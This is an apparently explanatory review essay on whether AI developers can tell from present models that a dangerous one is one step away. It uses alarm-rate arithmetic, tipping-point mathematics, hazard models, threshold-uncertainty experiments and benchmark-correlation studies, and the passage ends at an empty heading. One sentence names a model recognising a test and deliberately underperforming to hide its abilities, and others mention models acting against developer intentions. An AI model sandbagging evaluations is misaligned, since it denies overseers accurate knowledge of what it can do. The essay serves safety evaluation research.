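# Early warning of dangerous AI: can developers tell from their present system that a more dangerous one is near?

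## What does it mean for a dangerous AI system to be near the present one?

AI companies develop their most capable systems in generations. They train a model, test it, release it, and then train a larger or better one. Since about 2023, the testing has included evaluations of dangerous capabilities, which measure whether a model could, for instance, help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. The results bear on whether to release the tested model and whether to train another. The second decision is harder because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet.

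Suppose a developer has tested model N and found it safe, and has the chips and money to train model N+1 with several times as much computation. Could N+1 be dangerous? The only direct evidence comes from N, the models before it, and small experimental models that researchers train while preparing the new run. Whether this evidence is good enough depends on the "early-warning property" (a working name). AI development has this property if evidence from present systems reliably shows when a dangerous system is within the next step, even if nobody can describe that system in advance.

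### A map of AI systems

To say how near one AI system is to another, researchers need a way to measure the distance between them. They can score each system on a set of abilities and treat the scores as coordinates. Each system is then a point in a capability space, and each ability is an axis. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) contains a small example with eight axes, including language, social cognition and action planning. The systems in that study had similar profiles, strong in language and weak in planning, and differed mainly in overall level. Those eight axes may be enough for workplace tasks, but assessing safety requires others. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists nine abilities that could contribute to severe harm, including offensive hacking, deception, weapons acquisition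 and the development of new AI systems.

A score differs from the ability it is meant to measure. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, hold that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites this account and adds a distinction between competence (having the ability) and performance (displaying it). Testers observe only performance, so each coordinate on the map is an estimate. It will be too low if the testers' elicitation is poor, meaning that their prompts, tools or extra training fail to draw out the model's best work.

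The neighbourhood of model N consists of the systems a developer could produce from it in a single step of training, fine-tuning (a shorter round of training on selected material) or adding tools. Nearness depends more on the work needed than on the gap in scores, because a little work can greatly change what a system can do. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, point out that users kept finding ways to improve models after release, for example by asking a model to reason step by step or by connecting it to a search engine. So users, as well as the developer, can produce some of N's neighbours.

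A step is the change in a system between one round of safety tests and the next. Companies set their own test schedules, so they partly choose how large a step is. A developer who tests twice as often can turn a danger one step away into a danger two steps away without changing the models. In April 2023 Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison that developers could create a continuum of slightly better AIs by releasing successive checkpoints, the saved states of a model during training. At the other extreme, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, imagine a single jump from current chatbots to a system that makes all human economic activity obsolete. They think developers would very likely have failed to foresee some major problem in that case.

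The danger threshold is the level of ability at which a system could cause or enable severe harm if nobody did anything to prevent it. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) uses a similar criterion for what it calls tripwire capabilities, which would by default make a model a risk to society if its developer deployed it widely without safeguards. Shevlane and colleagues suggest that severe harm means tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They also expect the riskiest scenarios to combine several dangerous abilities, so the threshold need not be a fixed level of each ability. A model with moderate hacking skills and excellent long-range planning might cross it, while a model that is better at hacking but cannot plan might not. Nobody has established where the threshold lies, and Anderljung and colleagues concede that it is unclear where to draw the line.

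All of this concerns capability, which is what a model is able to do, rather than propensity, which is what it tends to do. A model can be dangerous without tending to disobey its user, as when it helps a malicious one, an example from CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*. To estimate how likely harm is, assessors need to study propensities too, according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). The danger threshold nevertheless rests on capability alone. A rule of thumb from Shevlane and colleagues explains why: developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it acts against its developer's intentions.

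### What a warning does to a probability

Let D be the hypothesis that a system beyond the danger threshold lies within one step of model N. Results from N give early warning only if they change the probability of D, so a test must trigger an alarm at a different rate when D is true than when it is false.

Suppose the developer puts the probability of D at 10% before seeing any results. The test sounds for 80% of nearby dangers, and it also sounds, falsely, in 20% of the cases where no danger is near. Now picture 1,000 development steps of this kind. A danger is near in 100 of them, and the test sounds in 80 of those. It also sounds in 180 of the other 900. That makes 260 alarms, 80 of them correct, so the probability of D after an alarm is

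P(D | alarm) = (0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 31%.

The test raises no alarm in the remaining 740 steps, and a danger is near in 20 of those, or just under 3%. An alarm roughly triples the developer's estimate of the chance that a danger is near, and the absence of one cuts it by almost three quarters.

Everything depends on how far apart the two rates are. The table keeps the starting probability at 10% and varies the test.

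| Alarm rate when a danger is near | Alarm rate when none is near | Probability of D after an alarm | Probability of D after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 31% | 3% |
| 80% | 5% | 64% | 2% |
| 40% | 20% | 18% | 8% |
| 50% | 50% | 10% | 10% |

A test that gives a positive result equally often in both cases provides no warning, even when its results look alarming. The third row shows the more realistic worry, that testers overlook half of the signs they should have found. Finding no signs then lowers the estimate only from 10% to 8%, so a developer who treats that result as clearance is relying on very little evidence. Present tests seem to err in this direction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) judges that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability, and that the worst behaviour testers find is typically only a lower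 bound on the worst possible.

The starting probability also matters. If the developer had thought a nearby danger as likely as not, an alarm from the test in the first row would raise the estimate to 80%, and no alarm would lower it to 20%. A clean result is therefore less reassuring the closer the developer already believes it is to the threshold. When the harm is tens of thousands of deaths, even a 3% chance is a lot. A test must have two different alarm rates to give any warning, but a policy that lets a developer proceed when there is no alarm needs a much better test than that.

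The rates in the example are invented, and nobody has good figures to replace them. To estimate how often a test gives a warning when danger is near, evaluators would need a series of cases in which danger was near. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), a paper on the assumptions behind AI evaluations, notes that evaluators have no such track record of forecasts and may not have many generations of models left in which to build one.

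### That, which and when

The early-warning property requires a developer to know only that a danger is near, not which danger it is or when it will arrive.

Developers can know that some danger is near without knowing which one, because a system could become dangerous in many ways. Suppose that five dangerous abilities each have an independent 10% chance of appearing within the next step. The probability that at least one appears is then 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, although any particular guess would probably be wrong. If the five always arrived together, the probability would be only 10%. A rise in general ability could also make some danger more likely by making many dangerous tasks a little more feasible at once.

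This kind of knowledge is different from caution. Evidence counts as a warning only if some possible result would have made the developer worry less. Anderljung and colleagues recommend that regulators assume the next generation of leading models could have dangerous capabilities, since nobody can reliably predict which models will. That may well be wise, but it is not a warning in the sense of the worked example. Like the test in the last row of the table, the advice would be the same before a harmless generation as before a dangerous one.

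The date can stay unknown too, because a step is an amount of change, not time. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind base their safety planning on approximate continuity, the assumption that general abilities grow fairly smoothly with computation, data and research effort, without large jumps. They don't assume that abilities grow smoothly over time. If AI systems take over much of AI research, work that now takes a year might take far less time, and the next step would come sooner without being any larger. A developer who correctly judged that a danger was one step ahead could then still be badly wrong about when it would arrive.

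Some of the responses that Shevlane and colleagues propose, such as delaying the training run or training a smaller model than planned, don't require a developer to identify the danger. Targeted defences do. For example, Shah and colleagues mention better detection of misuse as hacking abilities improve. To build that in advance, a developer has to know that hacking is the problem and have some idea of when it will arise, or the defence may not be ready.

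### From fire alarms to early-warning systems

The argument over warning signs is older than the tests. In *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017), who helped found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that no agreed signal would precede artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities as broad as a human being's. He started from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley put students in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Five of eight groups of three did not react. A student alone responded 75% of the time, but a student sitting with two actors who feigned indifference responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky argued that smoke is better evidence of fire than an alarm bell is, but people act on the bell because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He expected AI progress to produce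 signs like the smoke, whose meaning people could always dispute. For example, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo mastered the game of Go, one could take this as a sign that AGI was near or conclude that Go was easier than people had thought.

The essay also gives historical examples. In 1901, Wilbur Wright said that powered flight was fifty years away, and he and his brother flew two years later. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, but he oversaw one three years later.

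Most of this argument is about dates and public agreement, and the early-warning property requires neither. Fermi's story even gives the property some support. By Yudkowsky's account, Fermi no longer had such doubts three months before the reactor ran, because by then he was at the centre of the work and could see how to do it. A developer with model N on its own servers is closer to Fermi's position at that point than to the public's.

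Part of the essay does concern short-range forecasts, however. At a conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of leading AI researchers to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident nobody would achieve within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One named a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a system can work out what a pronoun refers to. The best systems then scored 50 to 60%. Within months, a new result reached up to 70%, which was still below the score the researcher had named but probably much closer to it than he or she had expected. These researchers were extrapolating from general knowledge of the field, though, not from tests designed to detect that a particular ability was near.

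Shevlane and colleagues proposed such tests in 2023. An accompanying post on DeepMind's website, by Shevlane (2023), was titled *An early warning system for novel AI risks*. A diagram in the paper, described there as purely illustrative, shows developers pushing a frontier outward until it comes close to "points in model space that could pose extreme risks". The paper proposes that before a large training run, a developer should evaluate weaker models, both earlier releases and experimental ones, and try to forecast the results of the planned run. The developer should then repeat the evaluations at regular intervals during training, and worrying results should be enough to delay or pause the run. Shevlane and colleagues claim only that weaker models "might provide early warning signs", and they list as a limitation that some abilities emerge only at greater scale.

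Critics consider that limitation decisive. CFG's *AI governance challenges part 1*, an article from a European think tank, argues that nobody can safely infer from one model's capabilities what the next, larger model will be able to do. CFG accepts that large models mostly improve gradually, but says that particular skills, such as answering questions in Farsi or doing complex arithmetic, have sometimes appeared or improved sharply after an increase in scale. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has called predicting a model's abilities before training "a fun guessing game" (quoted by Barnett and Thiergart).

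This is a strong objection to the claim that developers can foresee which abilities will appear. It is a weaker objection to the claim that they can tell when some kind of danger is close, because gradual general improvement may be enough of a sign. But if a harmless model lacks only one skill that would make it dangerous, and that skill appears without warning, developers will not be able to tell from the general trend that the danger is close.

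### What the inference needs

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart list seven assumptions that evaluators make when they forecast the next model from the present one. They accept that evaluators could feasibly track training inputs, but find that most of the other assumptions cannot be justified at present, especially for AI systems that might act on their own. In a later paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), they go further and call the assumptions behind such forecasts unjustifiable. Their lists overlap with six conditions that the early-warning property depends on.

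Early warning requires abilities to improve together closely enough that the overall gap between two systems is a usable measure of distance. Progress must be smooth, so that a moderate increase in computation, data or research effort does not bring a leap in ability. Dangerous abilities must have precursors, which are milder abilities that appear first and signal their approach. Testers must measure the present system accurately, because underestimating its abilities makes it seem further from the threshold than it is. The steps between tests must be small enough that a developer tests at least once between the first sign of a danger and the danger itself. Finally, the model must not hide its abilities, for instance by recognising a test and deliberately performing badly on it.

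## What can be learned about an unknown threshold by moving towards it?

Suppose none of those six conditions holds. The danger threshold lies somewhere ahead, nothing in the present system changes as a developer approaches it, and the only evidence is that no disaster has happened yet. This is the worst case for early warning, and it is simple enough to work out exactly.

### A threshold that gives no sign

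Let a developer move along a line on which position stands for how advanced its systems are, and let X be the unknown position of the threshold. If the developer has reached position s safely, X must be greater than s. The chance of crossing the threshold in the next step, of length d, is

P(X ≤ s + d | X > s) = P(s < X ≤ s + d) / P(X > s).

To calculate this, the developer needs a prior, which is a set of beliefs about where the threshold might be, formed before setting out. A developer with a uniform prior from 0 to 100 thinks the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in that range. If it reaches 60 without crossing the threshold, the threshold must be somewhere in the remaining 40 units, so a step of 5 units carries a risk of 5/40, or 12.5%. At 80, only 20 units remain, and the same step carries a risk of 25%.

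Another developer may think that each new unit of progress is as dangerous as the last, which implies an exponential prior. With a rate of 0.02 per unit, the risk of a 5-unit step is 1 − e^(−0.1), or 9.5%, whether the step starts at 60, 80 or anywhere else. A Pareto prior gives more probability to very distant thresholds. With an exponent of 1, the chance that the threshold lies beyond x is proportional to 1/x, and the risk of the same step falls from 5/65, or 7.7%, at 60 to 5/85, or 5.9%, at 80.

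| Prior | Risk of a 5-unit step from 60 | Risk of a 5-unit step from 80 | Risk of going all the way from 60 to 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0 to 100 | 12.5% | 25% | 50% |
| Exponential, rate 0.02 | 9.5% | 9.5% | 33% |
| Pareto, exponent 1 | 7.7% | 5.9% | 25% |

Three developers with the same clean record would therefore disagree about whether the danger is growing, and their record cannot show which of them is right. Reaching 60 safely rules out any threshold up to that point, but it doesn't help distinguish a near threshold from a distant one, because a developer would be certain to get that far whether the threshold was at 61 or 6,000. The doubling of the risk under the uniform prior comes entirely from the belief that the threshold cannot lie beyond 100, so it isn't evidence that the danger is near.

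It can also be reasonable to expect the risk to fall. A developer who believes that all units are equally dangerous, but doesn't know how dangerous, will take each safe step as evidence that the danger per unit is low. Averaging over exponential priors with different rates gives a falling risk like that of a Pareto prior. So a developer for whom nothing has gone wrong yet can soundly conclude either that the threshold must be getting close or that the next step is probably safe, depending on their prior. A record of safety gives no warning unless the developer assumes something about the threshold.

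The last column of the table shows that, in this setting, taking smaller steps doesn't reduce the total risk. Under the uniform prior, the developer has a 50% chance of crossing the threshold between 60 and 80, whether it covers the distance in four steps or in twenty. Without a signal to read between steps, testing more often only gives the developer more places to stop.

*A Class of Singular Control Problems with Tipping Points* (Décamps, Gensbittel and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem in the management of a natural resource. A manager draws on a reserve that fluctuates on its own and changes irreversibly for the worse if it falls to some unknown level. The manager runs an immediate risk of crossing this tipping point, and learns more about where it is, only when the reserve falls to a new low. In some versions of the problem, the manager's best strategy is to look for the tipping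 point "as fast as possible" by extracting at a very high rate. That can make sense for someone who notices the crossing at once and still has something worth managing afterwards, but a developer facing severe harm can't count on either.

In other models that Décamps and colleagues review, catastrophe comes some time after the threshold is crossed, and until then nobody knows about the crossing. Survival is then even weaker evidence, because the threshold may already have been crossed. AI could easily work like this, since a released model might be capable of severe harm for months before anyone used it that way.

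### Systems that slow down before they tip

Some systems change as they approach a threshold. When a storm stirs up a clear lake, the water settles again. If fertiliser keeps running into the lake, the forces that restore it weaken and it recovers more slowly each time, until algae take over and the water no longer clears. Scientists call this slower recovery critical slowing down. It is much better evidence than not having crossed the threshold so far, because an observer can measure it before the system crosses.

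Let y be a system's distance from its resting state and α the rate at which it returns there. Small random shocks keep pushing it away, so that

dy = −αy dt + σ dW,

where σ dW stands for the shocks. If an observer measures y at intervals of length Δ, a fraction φ = e^(−αΔ) of each disturbance remains, on average, at the next measurement. With monthly measurements and α at 1 per month, 37% of a disturbance remains after a month. With α at 0.1, 90% remains. At the tipping point α reaches zero and disturbances stop fading. The observer can therefore watch the system's ordinary fluctuations for a φ that creeps up towards 1.

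*Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues, 2025) turns this trend into a forecast. It uses a common model of a tipping point, the fold bifurcation, in which a stable state meets an unstable one and both disappear. Near this point, α² falls in a straight line if the pressure on the system rises steadily. For instance, if α² dropped from 0.9 to 0.6 in ten years, the line would reach zero in another twenty.

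The method works only under certain conditions, which Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026) list in *From trends to optimized forecasts*. A stable state must lose its stability as the system passes slowly through a bifurcation, the random shocks must be small and simple, and observers need frequent, high-quality data. The system must also be close enough to tipping for the simple formula to apply, and the pressure on it must change slowly and in a consistent direction. They add that it is often unclear how to check whether a real system meets these conditions.

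The signal can fail in several ways. A large enough shock can push a system into a new state without its stability weakening first, so there is no slowing down to detect. φ can also rise for reasons unrelated to tipping, which causes false alarms. A real trend may stop, for example if the pressure reverses, or a small tipping event may come before the large one the observer was trying to predict. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) reports that the signal gave no usable warning that a honey bee colony would collapse.

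A system's recovery rate can also fail to indicate how close it is to tipping when the pressure on it changes quickly compared with how fast it adjusts, because the system may then be far from any resting state. For such cases, *Evaluating the skill of a geometric early warning for tipping* (Ritchie, Kachhara and Ashwin, 2026) instead uses the distance between the system's present state and a moving boundary that separates the paths that will tip from those that won't. In a simplified model of the Atlantic Ocean's circulation, this distance predicted the outcome better than simple thresholds did. But to calculate the boundary, a forecaster has to know the equations that govern the system and how the pressure on it will develop, and a developer who knew that much about AI would have little need for an early-warning signal.

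Ashwin and colleagues found a related difficulty when one system drives another. When a slow system tips, it can abruptly increase the pressure on a faster one. If the faster system tips during this increase, any warning typically comes only while the slow system is tipping, even if the pressure on the slow system had been building for far longer.

### Scoring a warning

A forecast that a system will tip some day can never be proved wrong, so researchers now set a time horizon and check whether the system tips within it. They then count how often the alarm sounds when the system tips (the true positive rate) and when it does not (the false positive rate). Making the alarm more sensitive raises both rates. Plotting one rate against the other at every level of sensitivity gives a curve, and the area under it measures how well the signal distinguishes systems that tip from those that don't.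 The area is 1 for a perfect signal and 0.5 for one that does no better than chance.

To score an alarm at a single setting, Du Plessis and colleagues recommend informedness, which is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. An alarm with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% scores 0.6. The best setting depends on how much harm a missed warning and a false alarm would each do. Du Plessis and colleagues point out that if the precaution has no downside, one should take it regardless of the alarm.

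Ashwin and colleagues obtained these rates by simulating a simple system 1,000 times. They raised the pressure to a random level, below or above the tipping point, and scored their forecasts on 100 runs that tipped and 100 that did not. The forecasts could be good in this favourable case, where the pressure rose steadily past a fold. Neural networks that other researchers trained on simulated tipping events can do better than methods based on slowing down, but they are still prone to false alarms, especially on cases unlike their training data.

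All of this requires many examples with known outcomes. AI evaluators lack such a record, as Barnett and Thiergart noted, and they have no trusted simulator to make up for it. This problem is separate from how sensitive their tests of present models are.

### Is there anything like this in AI?

*Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) applies the mathematics of tipping points directly to AI. In the model, an AI system has a state x, which might be its degree of misalignment (how far its aims depart from those its developers intended), and a control parameter, also written α, although it is not a recovery rate. Below a critical value of this parameter, the system stays in a safe state. Above it, the safe state disappears and x jumps to a much larger value, causing correspondingly larger losses. Perrier derives that the probability of a very large loss is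 practically the same as the probability that the parameter exceeds its critical value.

This result follows from Perrier's assumptions that there is a threshold and a jump, and the paper contains no data. Perrier leaves open what the control parameter is, suggesting computation, data, the system's power or the strength of attacks on it. The worked example also fits these assumptions poorly. Its potential function, V = x³ − αx, has no resting state for negative α, and when α is just above zero the stable state grows gradually from nothing, as the square root of α/3, instead of jumping. Perrier's practical advice, to identify the critical parameters and keep them away from their thresholds, restates the developer's problem without solving it.

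More concrete evidence comes from single training runs. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) describes a quantity, derived by Hennick and Corlouer, that gives a slowing-down warning of certain transitions while a network trains. It also describes fine-tuning runs, studied by Arnold and Lörch, in which the size of the training updates peaked well before the model's behaviour changed abruptly. On a still smaller scale, Johnson and Huo's *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (2026) develops a theory of when a model's output turns from harmless to harmful, and demonstrates the effect in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019.

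None of this applies easily to the step from one model to the next. During a training run, researchers can measure the same network thousands of times as it gradually changes. Across generations they have only a handful of measurements, and the developer may have changed the data, the size of the network and the training method between them. Sudden changes occur in neural networks, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes them as an obstacle to forecasting, but they can happen without any slowing down beforehand.

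It is also unclear what would slow down. A lake returns to its resting state after a disturbance, but developers steadily increase the abilities of AI systems, and no obvious force brings those abilities back to an earlier level. A model reaches the danger threshold when it can do enough harm in the world, which depends on factors such as how hard it is to make a pathogen or break into a network. The model doesn't have to become unstable internally at that point. Nobody appears to have shown that AI development has the dynamics that produce critical slowing down. Until somebody does, developers learn very little from looking for the signal and not finding it.

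### The danger of having a system and the danger of building the next one

A model already in use can do harm even if nobody builds a stronger one, so the survival calculation may be wrong for AI when it treats a developer who stands still as safe. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, therefore separates two sources of danger, using a distinction from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. State hazard is the danger of having a system of a given capability in the world, and it builds up every month. Step hazard is the danger of training a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet, and it builds up with each unit of capability gained, however long that takes.

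Gan's companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), writes the total hazard at time t as

λ(t) = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S),

where F is capability, h is the state hazard, k is the step hazard per unit of capability, and S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both. Capability runs from 0, when AI automates the engineering side of AI research, to 1, when it surpasses the top human experts at practically everything. Adding up λ over the whole period gives a cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

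Under this formula, delay reduces the risk only if safety research makes good use of the extra time. A developer who pauses stops the step hazard for the time being, but the state hazard continues. A developer who advances more slowly faces the same step hazard and is exposed to the state hazard for longer. In Gan's main scenario, the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, with each source contributing half of the cumulative hazard. If development took twice as long and nobody learned anything about safety in the extra time, the probability would rise to 87.5%.

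The numbers in the scenario do not come from measurements.

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Duration at full speed | 18 months | Judgement of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group |
| Probability of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | Judgement of the AI Futures Project |
| Division between state and step hazard | Half each | Gan's assumption |
| Share of the hazard in the second half of the capability scale | Three quarters | Gan's assumption |
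| Reduction in hazard from a year of safety research at the usual level | 64% | Fitted to the AI Futures Project's judgement that regulation would cut the risk to 40% |

Gan presents these values as a scenario, not as estimates, and varies many of them. The fourth row matters most for early warning. Together with Gan's chosen curve, it makes the hazard per unit of capability nine times as high at the end of the period as at the beginning. This increase comes from Gan's assumptions, just as the rising risk of each step came from the uniform prior.

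The effect of safety research is no better known. Gan asks whether a regulator could cap the hazard at roughly 1% a month and also limit the delay to a year. Without protection, the hazard from the final model would be about 57 times the cap, so safety research would have to halve it 5.8 times. The fitted figures imply that each halving would take 2.9 months if all computation went into safety research, so the work would take about 17 of the 30 months available. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as this, no policy could meet both limits, and nobody has measured how productive it is. Enforcing the cap would also require outside assessors to observe the hazard itself. Gan's work clarifies what a pause can and cannot do, but it assumes the measurement that an early-warning system would have to provide.

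### How precise must a warning be to change behaviour?

When several developers approach the same threshold, a correct warning may not be enough to stop them, because each gains by going on even though a catastrophe would hurt them all. In Gan's scenario, three competing companies take 18 months to rush through a period that would take 69 months under a common rule, partly because each counts only its own share of the hazard it adds. No one has run an experiment on this with AI companies, but economists have tested a similar problem in the laboratory with climate change in mind.

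*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) reports an experiment with 500 students in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten poker chips bought at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, each member lost €15. Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips, while others knew only that a computer would draw it from a given range centred on 150 after they had contributed. The students announced targets and made non-binding pledges before contributing once.

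Theory predicts a sharp limit on how wide the range can be before players stop contributing enough to keep the group safe. Suppose everyone else is contributing enough for the group to reach the top of the range. A player's last chip costs €1 and returns €0.05, so its net cost is €0.95. If the range is w chips wide, that chip cuts the chance of losing €15 by 1/w, which is worth 15/w euros to the player. The chip is worth buying only if 15/w is at least 0.95, so w can be at most about 15.8. In a wider range, each player does better by contributing less, although the group would be better off safe.

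| Threshold (chips) | Value of the last chip to its buyer | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 exactly | €15.00 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The students behaved much as predicted. With a range of 10 chips, the six groups that were not certain to avoid the loss still had at least a 30% chance of doing so. With a range of 20 chips, all ten groups suffered the loss. Even a large cut in uncertainty, from 100 chips to 20, made no difference to the outcome. An earlier experiment, *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), found that uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be did not have the same effect as uncertainty about the threshold.

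The accuracy a warning needs depends on the size of the loss, so warnings about AI may not have to be accurate to within a few per cent. The dividing line equals the loss divided by the net cost of a chip, so a loss of €150 would have moved it from 15.8 chips to 158. By this logic, developers who expected to suffer greatly from a catastrophe should respond to a much vaguer warning. But the formula counts only each player's own loss, so a company that expected to bear little of the harm would need a very precise warning, however many other people were in danger. The students also knew the exact odds, and nobody can give AI developers a range with known probabilities. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* cites conflicting findings on whether groups do worse when the probabilities are unknown.

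In practice, a warning would reach people who had already been acting under uncertainty for some time. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reproduced this situation with 240 participants in groups of six. Over ten rounds, the players paid into a common fund, knowing that they would lose 90% of their remaining money if the total fell short of a threshold between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some groups unexpectedly learned that the range had narrowed. Narrowing it to $84–156 did not help. Those groups had a 38% chance of avoiding the loss, compared with 42% for groups that received no warning. Narrowing it to $108–132 clearly raised contributions in the remaining rounds. These groups had a 61% chance of avoiding the loss, but with ten groups in each condition, the difference from groups without a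 warning was not statistically significant. Groups that knew the threshold from the start avoided the loss 90% of the time. After the more precise warning, a group could have made itself completely safe by contributing $22 per player, but only two of the ten did so.

Those warnings did not change the expected threshold, but an AI developer may discover that the danger is closer than anyone thought. Hurlstone, White and Newell, in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, tested such a surprise on 750 people in groups of five. At half time, groups that had been aiming at a threshold of around 100 tokens learned that it was around 150. They sharply increased their contributions, but only 28% of groups reached 150 after a moderately precise warning and 36% after a very precise one. Of the groups that had faced a wide range around 150 from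 the start and received no warning, 28% also reached it. The warned groups fell short partly because a group on course for 100 tokens had contributed about 50 by half time and could add at most 100 more, so it could reach 150 only if every player gave the maximum in every remaining round.

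## Do AI abilities move together closely enough for distance to mean anything?

The calculations about an unknown threshold placed every system on a single line. Real systems have many abilities, and a developer can measure only some of them. If each ability varied independently, a developer could not use a model's scores in mathematics and programming to predict its skill at planning a cyberattack. Two models with almost identical scores could then differ greatly in how dangerous they were, so early warning depends on abilities rising together.

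How closely they must do so depends on how much the developer leaves untested. Suppose that every pair of abilities has the same correlation r across models, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means perfectly in step. A developer measures k abilities and uses them to predict one more. The best linear prediction explains a share

R² = k r² / (1 + (k − 1) r)

of the variation in the untested ability. With ten measured abilities, that share is 24% if r is 0.3, 67% if r is 0.7 and 89% if r is 0.9. Further tests help only up to a point, because the share never exceeds r. If r is 0.7, even a thousand tests leave 30% of the variation unexplained.

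### What the score tables show

Researchers estimate these correlations from tables with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark (a standard set of test questions or tasks). *AI Cartography*, a 2026 study of benchmark scores, describes the two extremes, one in which each benchmark measures an unrelated ability and one in which a single general ability accounts for everything the benchmarks have in common.

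Researchers usually use principal component analysis to find out where real models fall. The first component is the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. The second accounts for as much as possible of what remains, and so on. If ten benchmarks moved perfectly in step, the first component would explain all the variation, and if they were unrelated it would explain about a tenth. Psychologists have long used such methods on human test scores, where the first component typically explains 40–60% of the variation, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

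For AI models the figure is usually higher. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected benchmark scores for 77 open models from 21 families, where a family is a set of models of different sizes that a developer trains in much the same way. The first component was roughly an average of all the benchmark scores and explained nearly 80% of the variation. The second emphasised mathematics and coding, the third mainly programming, and the three together explained about 97%.

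Ruan and colleagues then described each model by its position S on these three components, and related S to the training computation C:

S ≈ θ log C + ν,

where θ and ν differ from family to family. They assumed that performance on any new task depends on S alone, through an S-shaped curve. To test this, they turned to benchmarks of models acting as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. They set aside the best models, fitted the curve to the weaker ones, and predicted GPT-4's agent scores accurately from its results on ordinary benchmarks. Early warning needs this kind of inference, from simple tests to a more complex ability. The case was a fairly easy one, though, because the agent tasks drew heavily on programming, which the ordinary benchmarks already covered.

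Later studies used newer models and other benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) both report a dominant general factor. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also finds one in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, but it explains less of the variation in scores.

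| Study | Data | Variation that the first component or factor explains | Further structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 models | Nearly 80% | Three components explain about 97% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% | None above chance |
| *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* | A dataset called WILD | Almost 70% | Up to three factors above chance in all |
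| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90% | A reasoning group and an execution group |
| Epoch AI | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards | About half | A second component, borderline |

The percentages are not directly comparable, partly because they depend on the number of benchmarks. If every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the first component explains 60% of the variation in five benchmarks but 51% in forty. Correlations are easier to compare. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, with 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different ones. That is close to the middle case in the worked example, where a developer can learn a good deal about an untested ability but remains uncertain about almost a third of the variation.

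Even these correlations may overstate how closely abilities move together. Models from 2019 are worse than models from 2025 at almost everything, and two abilities that both improve over time will correlate even if nothing else connects them. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates will tend to show higher correlations for this reason. Krakauer removed the trend over time from each benchmark and repeated the analysis. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, so most of the common factor remained. The trend is still useful evidence for a developer comparing its successive models, as long as whatever drives it continues, but it helps much less in comparing two models from the same month.

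### Turning many scores into one

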